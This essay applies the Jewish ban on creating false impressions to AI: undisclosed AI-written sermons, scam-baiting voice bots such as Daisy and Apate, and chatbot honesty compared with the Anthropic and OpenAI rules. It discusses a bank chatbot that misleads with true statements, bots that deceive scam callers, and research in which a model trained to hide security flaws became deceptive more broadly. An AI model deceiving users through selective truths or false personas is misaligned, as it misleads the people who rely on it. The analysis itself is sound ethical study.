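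The other was a short online essay on mental health by Rachael Keefe, a Protestant pastor in Minneapolis. She revealed in the last lines that ChatGPT had written it. Waiting until the end to disclose this is riskier in writing than in a sermon, because a reader who stops after two paragraphs never reaches the disclosure. A congregation is more likely to stay until the end, though people do walk out of sermons.

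### What congregants expect

Jason Miller, a rabbi in Detroit, applies genevat da'at to his fellow rabbis, writing that transparency is essential if they use AI to draft a sermon or even an email. Ben Newman, a rabbi who wrote a book encouraging clergy to use AI, also wants transparency about when it assists. In *Inscribing the Digital Golem*, he explains that he has dysgraphia, a condition that makes writing difficult, and that AI helps him organise his thoughts. He denies that AI text is plagiarism, because a model generates new sentences rather than copying old ones. Even if he is right, a congregation can still have a false impression of who wrote the sermon.

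Newman's essay accidentally discloses some of its AI use, because two chatbot replies remain in the published text. One of them introduces "a revised, extended Section V". Newman does give readers fair warning by telling them that he relies on AI for his writing, but few would guess from the word "assists" that it had redrafted whole sections.

Others think rabbis should not use AI to write sermons at all. DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, told Jewish Insider that people in religious communities would like at least one space free of machines. Lorie makes a similar point about what congregants want to hear, and mentions a rabbi who spends an hour preparing each minute of a sermon. Congregants who thank a rabbi for a sermon are partly thanking him for that work, so if AI produced it in thirty seconds, much of their gratitude is unearned.

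In Jewish Action's *When Rabbis Meet AI*, Menachem Penner, who heads the Rabbinical Council of America, imagines a rabbi with a good reason to use AI. The rabbi must speak at a wedding celebration that evening but has to rush to a hospital. Penner advises him to start the talk with AI, go to the hospital, then refine the draft and check every source. Penner does not discuss telling the guests about the AI. The rabbi's motive is excellent, and he could still act on it while telling them, "I was at the hospital this afternoon, so AI helped me with this."

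### When everyone does it

Student expects that the duty to disclose will shrink. He compares AI with the calculator, which counted as cheating when he was at school and which students now have to buy. Once teachers expect students to use AI, he writes, using it will no longer be genevat da'at, and he treats this as a matter of "when and not if". The rules on trade customs work the same way.

It is hard to know when expectations have changed. In *Assignments and Exams at University*, a student asked Avraham about using forbidden materials in a take-home exam and about using ChatGPT for seminar papers. Avraham answered that using the materials could be permitted if everyone clearly did so, but he didn't see how the student could know that they did. For ChatGPT, he referred the student to the lecturer's instructions and to what other students do.

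Surveys of clergy can't settle whether AI use in sermons must be disclosed, because genevat da'at depends on what the listeners believe. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of senior Protestant clergy in which 12% were comfortable using AI to write sermons and 43% saw its merits for preparation and research. A Lutheran pastor quoted in the same article says that clergy tend to talk about AI in hushed tones. If preachers keep the practice quiet, it can become very common without congregants learning to expect it.

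The person who gets the credit therefore shouldn't decide that the convention has changed. In a school, the teacher or the institution can decide, as Guttel says. A congregation's board could ask members what they expect and publish a policy. Until then, a rabbi should assume that some of his listeners still think he writes his own sermons. If 150 of his 200 congregants assume he uses AI, the other 50 are still mistaken. Karo let sellers mix wine where every buyer tasted it first, but not where only some did, and the same caution would protect those 50 congregants.

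A congregation can also make the rule stricter. My Jewish Learning's *Don't Let AI Write Your Sermons* recommends a policy of human-written sermons, with AI allowed for research, and warns that if AI sermons become normal, rabbis will lose the skill of writing them. Announcing such a policy would give a synagogue's members firm reason to believe that the rabbi wrote his own sermons. If he then secretly used AI to write one, he could no longer defend himself by pointing to what other synagogues do.

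### How much help needs disclosing

The table applies these arguments to a sermon and an essay in places where nobody has set a policy. Each row assumes that the speaker or student would otherwise say nothing about AI.

| What the AI does | A rabbi's sermon | A student's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No need to disclose | Usually no need, unless the teacher is marking the language |
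| Finds sources, which the author then reads | No need under genevat da'at, though Levine's rule on gratitude may require it | Usually acceptable, unless finding sources is part of the task |
| Turns the author's notes into a draft, which he rewrites thoroughly | Doubtful, so a general notice to the congregation is wise | Ask the teacher |
| Turns the author's notes into a draft, which he barely changes | Disclose | Don't hand it in unless the teacher allows it |
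| Writes the whole text from a short request | Disclose before or during the sermon | Don't hand it in unless the teacher allows it |

Undisclosed AI help misleads an audience if the AI did the part for which they give the author credit. The amount of text the AI changed is only a rough guide to this. Having AI correct one word in a spelling test misleads the teacher about the skill she is testing, while a scientist who is bad at spelling can have AI correct every line of a paper without misleading anyone about the science.

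Lorie once gave ChatGPT her own bullet points for a talk at the end of Yom Kippur, and it returned something that read like a poem. Listeners would have been right to credit her for the ideas, but not for the language. She later decided to write her own material, partly because the result seemed banal on a closer look. Better models may remove that objection, but listeners would then have more reason to admire language she didn't write.

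A rabbi who uses AI every week could put a standing notice in the synagogue newsletter, such as "I often use AI to draft my sermons from my own notes." If his congregants read the newsletter, he wouldn't need to repeat this each Saturday. The notice would not be enough for a eulogy. A family hearing their mother described will probably think the rabbi chose the words himself, and if he didn't, he should tell them privately before the funeral.

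## May one deceive a deceiver, and may an AI do it?

A man who phones pensioners and pretends to be from their bank has a much weaker claim to the truth than a congregation, which has done nothing to lose its right to know who wrote a sermon. Several passages in the Talmud let people deceive someone who is cheating them, but each permits less than it first seems to.

### Jacob, Rachel and Laban

In Genesis 29:12, Jacob tells Rachel that he is the brother of her father, Laban, though he is Laban's nephew. The Talmud explains this with a conversation between them (Megillah 13b, translated on Sefaria). Jacob asks Rachel to marry him, and she agrees but warns him that her father is a swindler and will outwit him. Jacob answers that he is Laban's "brother in deception". When she asks whether righteous people may deceive, he says yes and quotes 2 Samuel 22:27, "with the perverse you will show yourself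 subtle". PJ Media's *This Week's Torah Portion* (2015) gives Bava Batra 123a as a parallel.

This is weaker support for a broad licence than it sounds, because the verse comes from a song in which David describes how God treats people, and the conversation is a story rather than a legal ruling. Jacob's plan is also mild. Rachel expects Laban to substitute her older sister Leah at the wedding, so Jacob gives Rachel secret signs by which he can recognise her. The signs work like a password and would affect Laban only if he tried to cheat.

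The plan failed because Rachel realised that Leah would be humiliated when Jacob asked for the signs, so she told Leah what they were. The Talmud praises Rachel for this, although it meant Jacob married the wrong sister. According to The Algemeiner's *Shabbat Toldot* (2022), the rabbis saw Laban's trick as Jacob's punishment for dressing as his brother to deceive their father, Isaac. Isaac was not a swindler, so Jacob's argument to Rachel would not have excused that deception.

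### Robbers, tax collectors and runaway workers

The Mishnah permits a man to vow to murderers, robbers or tax collectors that his produce is *terumah*, the share set aside for priests, or that it belongs to the king, even if neither is true (*Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 3 Mishnah 4*). The historical note in *Mishnah Nedarim 3:4* explains that such vows could exempt him from Roman taxes and customs, which the rabbis of Palestine regarded as robbery. Hadran's *Taxman* (2022) cites Zeev Safrai's view that even the words for murderers and robbers refer to kinds of tax collector.

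The editors of the Talmud objected that Shmuel also taught the law of the land is binding. They answered that the Mishnah means a collector who takes as much as he likes, or one who appointed himself. My Jewish Learning's *Nedarim 28* calls the second kind "self-appointed thugs". Rav Ashi gave a third answer, that the collector is not Jewish. Maimonides apparently accepted this because he assumed that such collectors took more than they were due. Karo included all three kinds of collector in the Shulchan Arukh.

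Later authorities disagreed about a collector who has a legal right to some of the money but takes too much. Suppose a man with 100 coins owes a tax of 10, and the collector takes a quarter of whatever he finds. Dafyomi.co.il's *May One Deceive a Corrupt Tax Collector?* summarises several opinions:

- Moses Isserles thought the man must still pay the 10 coins, because evading them would be like stealing from a thief.
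- Joshua Falk let him lie about how much he has. If he admits to only 40 coins, the collector takes the correct 10.
- The Taz, a seventeenth-century Polish commentary, let him evade the whole tax if he has no other way to avoid the excess. At another opportunity he should discreetly pay extra to make up for it.
- The Mabit, a sixteenth-century authority in Safed, thought that a collector who takes too much loses his right to collect anything.

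The first three opinions limit the deception to the amount of the wrong. The Mishnah is less strict about what a person says to a robber. The school of Shammai would not let him volunteer a vow, or vow more than the robber demanded, but the school of Hillel, which the law usually follows, allowed both. This makes sense, since a frightened person can't be expected to work out the smallest lie that would save him.

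The Talmud also permits a trick against people who are not thieves. If workers walk out on a job that can't wait, such as taking soaking flax out of the water, the employer may promise them two coins instead of one and then pay only one. According to Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 76b*, he may do this only if he can't hire anyone else. In Dafyomi.co.il's *Workers Who Retracted from Davar Ha'Avud*, the Rosh, an authority of about 1300, adds that an employer who could have hired others must pay what he promised. Maimonides let workers leave if they fell ill or a relative died, so the employer may not trick them in those cases.

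### Stealing back your own property

Ben Bag Bag forbade a man from secretly taking back even his own belongings. If genevat da'at is a kind of theft, tricking a swindler is hard to justify.

One answer is that the law is less strict than Ben Bag Bag. Zimmerman, in *Geneiva and Gezeila*, notes that other rabbis disputed Ben Bag Bag's view. In the Talmud's discussion (on Sefaria), everyone agrees that a person may take the law into his own hands if he would otherwise suffer a loss. They disagree only about cases where he could go to a judge without losing anything.

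The victim still can't take whatever he thinks he is owed. The Jewish Press' *Taking The Law Into One's Own Hands* (2023) recounts how Rav Huna's 400 jugs of wine turned to vinegar. His colleagues told him this was his punishment for withholding a tenant farmer's share of the vines, although the tenant had been taking more than his share. The Mordechai, a thirteenth-century German work, concludes that a victim may take back the stolen object itself without going to court, but not something else in its place, because he might misjudge its value. In a later case, a potato seller discovered that his partner had been falsifying the accounts. A rabbi let the seller secretly take back the money because the seller knew exactly how much was missing.

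The Minchat Chinukh is harder to reconcile with these permissions. As quoted in Avraham's *On Theft* (2007), it says that a person may not steal even his own property, so that he does not learn "this bad trait". Maimonides gave a similar reason for forbidding theft as a joke, "lest one habituate oneself to such conduct" (*The Laws Pertaining to Theft*). If the concern is habit, the other person's guilt makes no difference, because tricking swindlers is also practice in trickery.

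The best way to reconcile the texts is to ask whether the victim has an honest alternative. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 28* gives the example of a neighbour who borrowed a ladder, ignored requests to return it, and left it in an open garage. The owner can knock on the door and say he is taking it back. A farmer can't do that with an armed robber, and the employer may trick his workers only when he can't hire others. Under the Rav Pe'alim, a collection of responsa from Baghdad, a cheated partner should likewise recover his losses openly if he can. This test leaves fewer occasions for deception, though the danger of it becoming a habit remains.

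### Four conditions

Taken together, the sources support deceiving a deceiver under four conditions, though no text lists them:

1. **He is actually doing wrong.** The permission covers a rogue tax collector but not an honest one, and workers who walk out but not those who fall ill.
2. **The aim is to prevent or recover a loss.** As Zimmerman explains, the Talmud forbids stealing even to annoy someone, with every intention of giving the object back. Revenge is therefore a poor excuse.
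3. **No honest method would work, and the deception goes no further than it needs to.** Falk's taxpayer lies only to bring the bill down to the right amount. The school of Hillel would allow more leeway in an emergency.
4. **It does not harm anyone else.** This has the least direct support. But Isserles protected the king's lawful tax from a quarrel with his collector, and the Talmud praises Rachel for sparing Leah, who would have suffered from a precaution against Laban.

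### Daisy and Apate

In November 2024 the British phone company Virgin Media O2 introduced Daisy, a voice bot that sounds like a talkative grandmother. Several AI models work together to listen to the caller and reply immediately. SENSI's *This 'lifelike' AI granny is infuriating phone scammers. Here's how* explains that Daisy answers special numbers O2 set up. A scammer who dials one hears about cricket or lemon meringue pie but gets no money.

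O2 said that Daisy had kept many fraudsters talking for 40 minutes at a time. ISPreview reported that Daisy had spoken to more than 1,000 scam callers and wasted "hundreds of hours" of their time. If that means 300 hours, the average call lasted about 18 minutes. In *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers' time*, Willison (2025) found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a serious project or a short-term marketing gimmick.

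Apate.ai, a company that grew out of Macquarie University in Sydney, runs a larger system. It works with phone companies to maintain a network of numbers for scammers to find, and its bots answer calls and texts. The bots' personas vary in age, gender and tone, and the company has trained them to use Australian slang and humour to make them harder for scammers to detect. The bots also collect information about each scam, which Commonwealth Bank uses to warn customers and block payments.

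In June 2025 CommBank (2025) reported that the system had diverted hundreds of thousands of scam calls. Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* reports 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots. A February update from CommBank (2026) lists the partnership with Apate but gives no new number of calls. It reports that customers' fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, but credits much of this to a different use of AI, checking more than 20 million payments and sending about 40,000 warnings a day. Apate's information may have improved those warnings, but the update doesn't estimate by how much.

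These figures measure how busy the bots are, not how many people they have saved from fraud. The argument that they save anyone is that they use up human callers' time. ISPreview explains that scammers dial huge numbers of people automatically and use human callers only for the few who seem likely to fall for it, so a caller who spends an hour with Daisy can't spend it on a real pensioner. This argument gets weaker as scammers replace their callers with AI, since a machine can talk to Daisy and thousands of pensioners at once. Daisy then deceives no person during the call, so genevat da'at hardly applies, but wasting the machine's time achieves little. Apate's bots could still identify which bank account the scammers are using.

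### Do the bots meet the conditions?

Unless an exception applies, a call with Daisy would be genevat da'at, because the scammer wastes his time believing he is talking to a possible victim. If the bot gives him a false name or card number, it also lies to him, so the company needs a permission as broad as the one for false vows.

The farmer in the Mishnah was protecting his own produce, whereas Daisy has no savings to protect. This difference is not a strong objection, because it would be strange if a farmer could mislead a robber about his own grain but not about his neighbour's.

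Baiting scammers is more troubling, because the robber came to the farmer, whereas O2 and Apate want scammers to find their numbers. That looks like placing a stumbling block before them. But the scammers are already calling people, and without the bot they would spend that time on someone with money to lose. The objection would be stronger if a company used a bot to tempt people who had never tried to defraud anyone.

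Motive is easier to judge with human scambaiters, who pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. One of the best known, Kitboga, told AARP that making scammers struggle with a fake password screen would be "a little revenge" and would also waste their time and collect information. A bot feels no resentment, but its owner might still program it to humiliate callers for a funny recording, which would go beyond protection. Breaking into a scammer's computer would too, and Purdue cyberTAP points out that it can be a crime, even though wasting a scammer's time on a call is legal.

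AI does have one advantage over human scambaiters, in that a bot can do the work without exposing anyone to a criminal. A journalist for Which? spent 20 minutes with a scammer who claimed to work for HP, pretending to be bad with computers. The journalist had specialist advice and safeguards, and warned readers not to copy the experiment.

O2 also has to be honest with its own customers, who have done nothing to lose the protection of the ban. If its advertising led them to think that Daisy intercepts calls to their phones, they would have a false sense of security.

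### A wrong number

Suppose an elderly man tries to call his sister, gets one digit wrong and reaches Daisy. He is lonely and enjoys the conversation, so he stays on the line for half an hour. He has done nothing wrong, yet the company has misled him into thinking that a person was enjoying the conversation too.

Using numbers reserved for scammers makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a bot will deceive an innocent caller. If one in 1,000 of 300,000 callers had misdialled, the bots would have deceived 300 innocent people. The Mordechai worried that a victim who takes his own compensation may misjudge what he is owed, and a company that decides for itself who is a scammer can also be mistaken. The bot should therefore answer neutrally and start pretending only after the caller has said something fraudulent, such as asking for a password. If the caller has misdialled, the bot should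 tell him so.

A general assistant has a harder problem because it has only the user's word for what happened. A user who asks it to string along "a scammer" by email may be writing to a former business partner or his ex-wife. If the messages don't show an attempted fraud, the assistant should help him end the correspondence or report it, rather than invent a false identity for him.

### A trafficked caller

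Some scammers are victims themselves. Criminal gangs have lured people abroad with offers of work, locked them in compounds and forced them to defraud strangers. A caller forced to do this would still take a pensioner's savings if he could, so the pensioner may lie to protect them.

It doesn't follow that a company may waste as much of the caller's time as possible. His bosses may punish him if he brings in no money that day, and he can't simply leave. Maimonides treated a worker who left because of illness differently from one who broke his word. Likewise, a man who runs scams under threat deserves more consideration than one who chose the work.

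This is a reason to prefer short calls that collect information. Once Apate's bot has the bank account details, it could end the conversation, and the bank could block payments to the account. A 40-minute call might protect one or two more people, but the company can't tell from the caller's voice how much it will harm him. If he hints that he is a prisoner, the bot should stop pretending and pass on whatever might help the police find him.

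### A copied voice

A company might want its bot to sound like a particular person, perhaps an 83-year-old customer whom scammers have called several times. If the company copies her voice without asking, it exposes her to risks for other people's benefit. Scammers may decide she is gullible and call her again, or record the bot and use the recording to fool her family.

Her consent would remove part of the objection, but it wouldn't protect a grandson who hears the recording. An invented voice would work just as well. TweakTown's *'Worst nightmare' AI Granny deployed to combat phone scammers* quotes O2's explanation that Daisy works by "playing on scammers' biases about older people", which any convincing elderly voice can do. Copying a real person's voice therefore fails the third condition as well as the fourth.

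### Does deceit become a habit?

The Minchat Chinukh's worry about character may apply more literally to an AI than to a person, because training can change how a model behaves in situations the training never covered.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then also gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples used the same code but the users said they wanted the flaws for a computer security class.

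This is only indirect evidence about Daisy, since the experiment involved code rather than phone calls, and newer models may react differently. Still, it suggests that the Minchat Chinukh was right to worry about the trait as well as the victim. It also suggests that a legitimate reason can limit what a model learns from the practice, though the Minchat Chinukh did not accept such a reason as an excuse for a man stealing back his own property.

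A company that trains a bot on thousands of conversations with scammers should therefore make the reason for the deception clear in the training and keep that model away from its ordinary customers. Before using the same model on its helpline, the company should test whether it invents facts or claims to be human when an honest caller asks about a bill. A general model that plays a grandmother only when instructed carries less risk of this kind, because the company hasn't trained it to deceive. But the company still has to make sure that nobody can use the persona on an innocent caller, such as a man trying to reach his sister.

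## How does the ban compare with rules against lying?

Suppose an investment fund gains 5% a year for nine years and then loses 60% in the tenth. A customer asks his bank's chatbot how the fund has done, and it answers, "It rose in nine of the last ten years." That is true, but if he had invested $10,000 at the start, he would now have only $6,205, a loss of 38%. Anyone who bought at the start of a later year and held on would have lost an even larger share of their money.

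The answer misleads because it gives the number of good years but leaves out how much the fund lost in the bad one. The fund would have needed to gain almost 11% in each good year to break even. The usual warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results wouldn't help, because the customer's mistake is about the past.

A lie-based norm permits the chatbot's answer. An impression-based norm forbids it, since the customer will probably think that the fund made money.

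### What counts as a lie

A human adviser who says the same sentence, hoping that his customer will draw the wrong conclusion, is not lying, but he deceives the customer if the customer draws it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mahon gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. Mahon defines deceiving someone as intentionally causing him to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a lie that nobody believes does not deceive anyone.

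Thomas Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), thinks a person can lie without intending to deceive. In one of his examples, a student who has cheated tells the dean that he is innocent. The student knows the dean won't believe him, but he denies cheating because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student *warrants* his statement, which roughly means that he gives his word that it is true.

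Jennifer Saul also uses the idea of warranting in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). She limits lying to what a speaker actually says, and excludes metaphor, irony and exaggeration. A speaker can mislead through what he leaves the listener to work out.

All three philosophers would say the adviser didn't lie. The student is the reverse case. He lies but doesn't commit genevat da'at against the dean, because he gives the dean no false impression.

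### Does the listener share the blame?

Many people think misleading someone is less bad than lying to him. The best argument for this, which Jonathan Adler discussed in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), is that the listener shares responsibility for his mistake. Someone who believes a lie has only trusted the speaker, but a person misled by a true statement has also drawn a conclusion from it, and rational adults are responsible for their own conclusions. The bank's customer, for example, could have asked how much the fund gained or lost.

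Saul replies that a victim's share of the responsibility doesn't reduce the wrongdoer's. A burglar who walks in through an unlocked door is as guilty as one who picks the lock. She also describes a dying woman who asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him yesterday and knows that he died soon afterwards. The visitor could say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy", which is true. It is hard to believe that choosing the true sentence makes the deception any better, whether one thinks it kind or cruel.

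Another reason not to blame the listener is that nobody can hold a conversation without drawing conclusions. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example of a driver who has run out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that it may be open, since there would otherwise be no point in mentioning it. Someone who mentions the garage knowing that it is closed misleads the driver by relying on the kind of inference that ordinary conversation requires.

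Tosafot's rule about the self-deceived listener supports a limited version of Adler's argument. Under the rule, the listener is at fault only if he had reason to suspect the truth, and drawing a conclusion isn't careless in itself. A professional investor should notice that the chatbot hasn't mentioned the size of the gains and losses, but an ordinary customer who asked how the fund had done and got what sounded like an answer has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

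Adler's argument is stronger for chatbots, as a company might point out, because a user can ask as many follow-up questions as he likes without embarrassment. This helps users who are already suspicious, but the customer who thinks he has had good news sees no reason to ask.

A strict ban on lying can also make misleading truths more attractive. In a story philosophers often discuss, the fourth-century bishop Athanasius was fleeing by boat when his pursuers, who didn't recognise him, asked whether Athanasius was near. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Someone who thinks every lie is wrong needs answers like this in an emergency. They are less necessary under halakhah, which lets a farmer make a false vow to a robber. Halakhah can therefore forbid misleading truths in ordinary life without leaving a fugitive defenceless.

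### Emphasis and omission

The bank could program its chatbot to answer the customer in several other ways.

| Answer | Lie-based norm | Impression-based norm |
|---|---|---|
| "It has never had a losing year." | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "It rose in nine of the last ten years." | Permitted | Forbidden |
| "In a typical year it gained 5%." | Permitted | Forbidden |
| "It gained 5% a year for nine years and then lost 60%." | Permitted | Doubtful |
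| "$10,000 invested ten years ago would now be worth $6,205." | Permitted | Permitted |

The fourth answer gives the customer all the figures, but he may still misunderstand them. If he adds nine gains of 5% and subtracts 60%, he will think the fund is down 15% when it is down 38%. The bank could fairly say the arithmetic is his responsibility, but the mistake is common, and a company that wants customers to understand their investments can have the chatbot calculate the overall return.

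Emphasis can mislead even when an answer leaves nothing out. Suppose a buyer asks an AI to summarise a surveyor's report on a house, and it writes six sentences about the new kitchen and one about the sinking foundations. Every sentence is accurate, but the buyer will assume the kitchen matters more, because people expect a summary to give the most space to the most important points. The Mishnah's seller did something similar when he cleaned only the beans at the top of the bin.

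Omissions are harder to judge because every answer leaves something out. Carson distinguishes withholding information from deceiving, but thinks withholding becomes deception when the listener clearly expects to be told. His example is a tax adviser who knows a client could claim a valuable exemption and doesn't mention it. The client naturally concludes that he can't claim one.

Under Carson's test, a stranger could keep quiet about the fund's loss, but a financial adviser could not. Karo's rules similarly require a seller to disclose defects even if the buyer doesn't ask. So if a customer asks the chatbot only about the fund's fees and then says he wants to buy, the chatbot should mention the loss. It doesn't have to if he only wants the fees for a school project.

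### Can a machine lie?

Avraham, who holds that a machine can't lie, would object to treating the chatbot like the human adviser. He starts from the conversation in which a chatbot gave a rabbi several answers and then apologised, saying they were unfounded. If a person did this, Avraham writes, we would conclude he had lied, because he learned nothing new between giving the answers and withdrawing them.

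A liar thinks X and says Y. Avraham argues that to do the same, a machine would have to compute X and then decide to print Y, and that no process in its hardware or software could produce that decision. Free will would have to move the machine's electrons, he says, which he considers absurd. He adds that people who imagine machines lying usually deny that free will moves anything even in a human brain.

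Avraham concludes that a machine can't do anything intentionally or unintentionally. In his view, a programmer's instruction to print Y whenever the machine gets X doesn't change this, because the instruction is part of the computation. But he doesn't think being unable to act intentionally makes machines morally better than people, because people deserve credit for choosing not to lie when they could.

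His answer about the programmer's instruction is the weakest part of the argument, because the machine can keep using the first result after it prints the second. Suppose the bank's system calculates that the fund lost 38%, tells customers that the fund gained, and uses the correct figure to keep the fund out of the bank's own portfolio. Even if the system has no thoughts, it treats customers the way a liar would, and researchers can detect the discrepancy by comparing what it prints with what it does.

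### Does a false impression need an intention?

A norm against false impressions concerns what the customer came to believe, so it seems to avoid Avraham's problem as long as it doesn't require an intention to mislead. Lev's definition of genevat da'at includes false impressions given in good faith, so it can apply to a machine without a mind. Weiss's definition requires an intention to deceive, which a machine can't have if Avraham is right, though the people who run it can.

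Ward and colleagues also require intention in their definition of deception, but they avoid Avraham's objection by defining intention and belief through behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends a result if acting differently would have suited it just as well had the result been guaranteed anyway. It believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that the statement was false.

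The bank's engineers could test the chatbot for both:

- **Intention:** They simulate a customer who hasn't decided whether to buy, and the chatbot tells him that the fund rose in nine of ten years. They then simulate one whose purchase is already certain, and it tells him about the overall loss. This suggests that it used the first answer to get the sale.
- **Belief:** They ask the chatbot which funds suit the bank's own pension scheme. It avoids this one, just as it does when they tell it outright that the fund lost money. When they tell it that the fund made money, it recommends it.

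If a customer then buys because he believes the fund made money, the chatbot has deceived him under this definition. The bank now knows enough to fix the chatbot, even if "intention" is only a metaphor here, as Avraham could say.

The definition would miss a different chatbot that picked up the sentence from thousands of brochures and repeated it to every customer, whether or not they had already bought the fund. This chatbot wouldn't be using the sentence to achieve anything, so it wouldn't intend to deceive, but the customers would be just as mistaken.

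Removing the requirement of intention would make the rule too strict. A weather forecaster who honestly gives a 90% chance of a dry day would have done wrong whenever it rained. A better condition for AI is whether the system, or the company that runs it, could have predicted the false impression. The bank could easily have predicted how customers would read the brochure's sentence. The forecaster told people the chance of rain, so they had no false impression of it.

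### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI limits its honesty rules to lies. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) does not make honesty an absolute limit but describes it as close to one. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This rule covers white lies and false impressions that Claude intentionally creates with technically true statements or selective framing, so it would forbid the sentence about the fund.

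The forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* lists a related protection for users. A business may limit what Claude does, but may not turn Claude against its users, for example by having it create false urgency. A shop could tell Claude to discuss only mattresses, but could not tell it to invent a deadline.

Anthropic applies these rules to sincere assertions but not to what it calls performative ones, such as arguing the other side of a debate or playing a character. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz describes a similar personal code that also allows him a brief falsehood for the sake of a good joke, as long as it is harmless and he corrects it within a few minutes. The same exception could cover the rabbi who revealed halfway through a sermon that AI had written it.

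OpenAI published the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

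The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), treated both making false statements and deliberately withholding important information as lying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI probably still objects to misleading omissions. The 2025 rule was a default that users could override, for instance by asking the model to bluff in a game. Such a bluff doesn't violate genevat da'at, because the user who asked for it expects it.

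The 2025 rule was about misleading the *user*, whereas Anthropic's covers anyone Claude deals with. Genevat da'at is closer to Anthropic's rule on this point. A supplier who gets an email from a user's agent can complain that the agent misled him, even though he isn't the user.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says the Claude constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Maimonides used both approaches for genevat da'at. His laws of sales make it easier to tell whether a seller has broken a rule, while his laws of character help more with cases nobody thought to list.

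Examples can help with unlisted cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec are too easy because several reasons support the same answer. A model that learns from an example of an outright lie may not work out what is wrong with "nine of the last ten years".

Genevat da'at also raises a question about OpenAI's new guidance on memory. As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI wants its models to use what they remember about a user silently or naturally where possible. This does no harm when a vegetarian asks where to eat and gets vegetarian restaurants. But if he asks for the ten best restaurants in Lisbon and the model silently leaves out those without vegetarian dishes, he may tell a friend that these are the best in the city. Adding a few words, such as "for a vegetarian", would prevent the mistake.

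Some persuasion needs a rule even though it misleads nobody. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbade its models to write political messages designed to manipulate particular people, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Neither a rule against lying nor genevat da'at would cover the letter, because every statement in it could be true and leave the neighbour with no false belief. OpenAI kept the rule separate from honesty and made it root-level, which means no user or developer can override it.

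### Where genevat da'at is stricter and where it is more lenient

The table compares five kinds of answer about the fund. For OpenAI, it assumes that the new version keeps the 2025 rule on omissions.

| Case | Lie-based norm | Genevat da'at | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A lie:** "It has never had a losing year." | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the listener can see that it is false | Forbidden | Forbidden by default |
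| **A misleading truth:** "It rose in nine of the last ten years." | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by default |
| **The user's own error:** he misreads $6,205 as $62,050 and says how pleased he is. | No duty to correct him | No duty to correct him, unless the bank is selling him the fund | Claude should normally correct him | The model should normally correct him |
| **A confident guess:** the chatbot states a return for a year on which it has no data. | Permitted, if it doesn't believe the figure is false | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by default |
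| **Labelled fiction:** the user asks for a story about a fund that never loses money. | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Genevat da'at treats misleading truths and confident guesses more strictly than a rule against lying does. It also covers acts that assert nothing. Suppose an assistant has no tool for making presentations but offers to turn a user's notes into a full one, because it predicts that he will decline and be grateful for the offer. The assistant has done what the host did with the empty flask, and a rule against lying wouldn't apply.

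Both companies' rules are stricter than Karo's when the error is the user's own. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to volunteer relevant information by default, which would normally include telling a user that they had misread a figure.

Halakhah as a whole is also more lenient about kind falsehoods. In the Talmud (Ketubot 16b–17a), the schools of Hillel and Shammai debate what guests should sing about a bride at her wedding. The school of Shammai would describe her as she is, while the school of Hillel would call every bride beautiful and graceful. When the school of Shammai objects that the Torah says to keep far from a false matter, the school of Hillel replies that if a man has made a bad purchase in the market, one should surely praise it to him.

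Anthropic's ban on white lies is closer to the school of Shammai. The school of Hillel's comparison with the man in the market suggests that it permits such praise only when it can't lead to a bad decision, since the man has already bought the thing. The same reasoning would allow a friend to praise a poem that someone has just read at his mother's funeral. It wouldn't allow a chatbot to praise a weak novel when the author has asked whether to give up his job to write.

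The honour exception and the permissions to deceive swindlers also allow more than a simple rule against lying does. A company could adopt a norm against creating false impressions without these exceptions, and Anthropic's rule against white lies excludes the mildest of them.

### What honesty tests measure

A company's rules describe how it wants a model to behave, and the model may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models comply. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, with improvements on honesty and transparency. The test scores a model's responses against the rules, so it could detect a misleading sentence if a rule or example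 made clear what was wrong with it, but it doesn't measure what users understood.

Tests for deception are hard to compare partly because researchers don't agree on what deception is. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, of which 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

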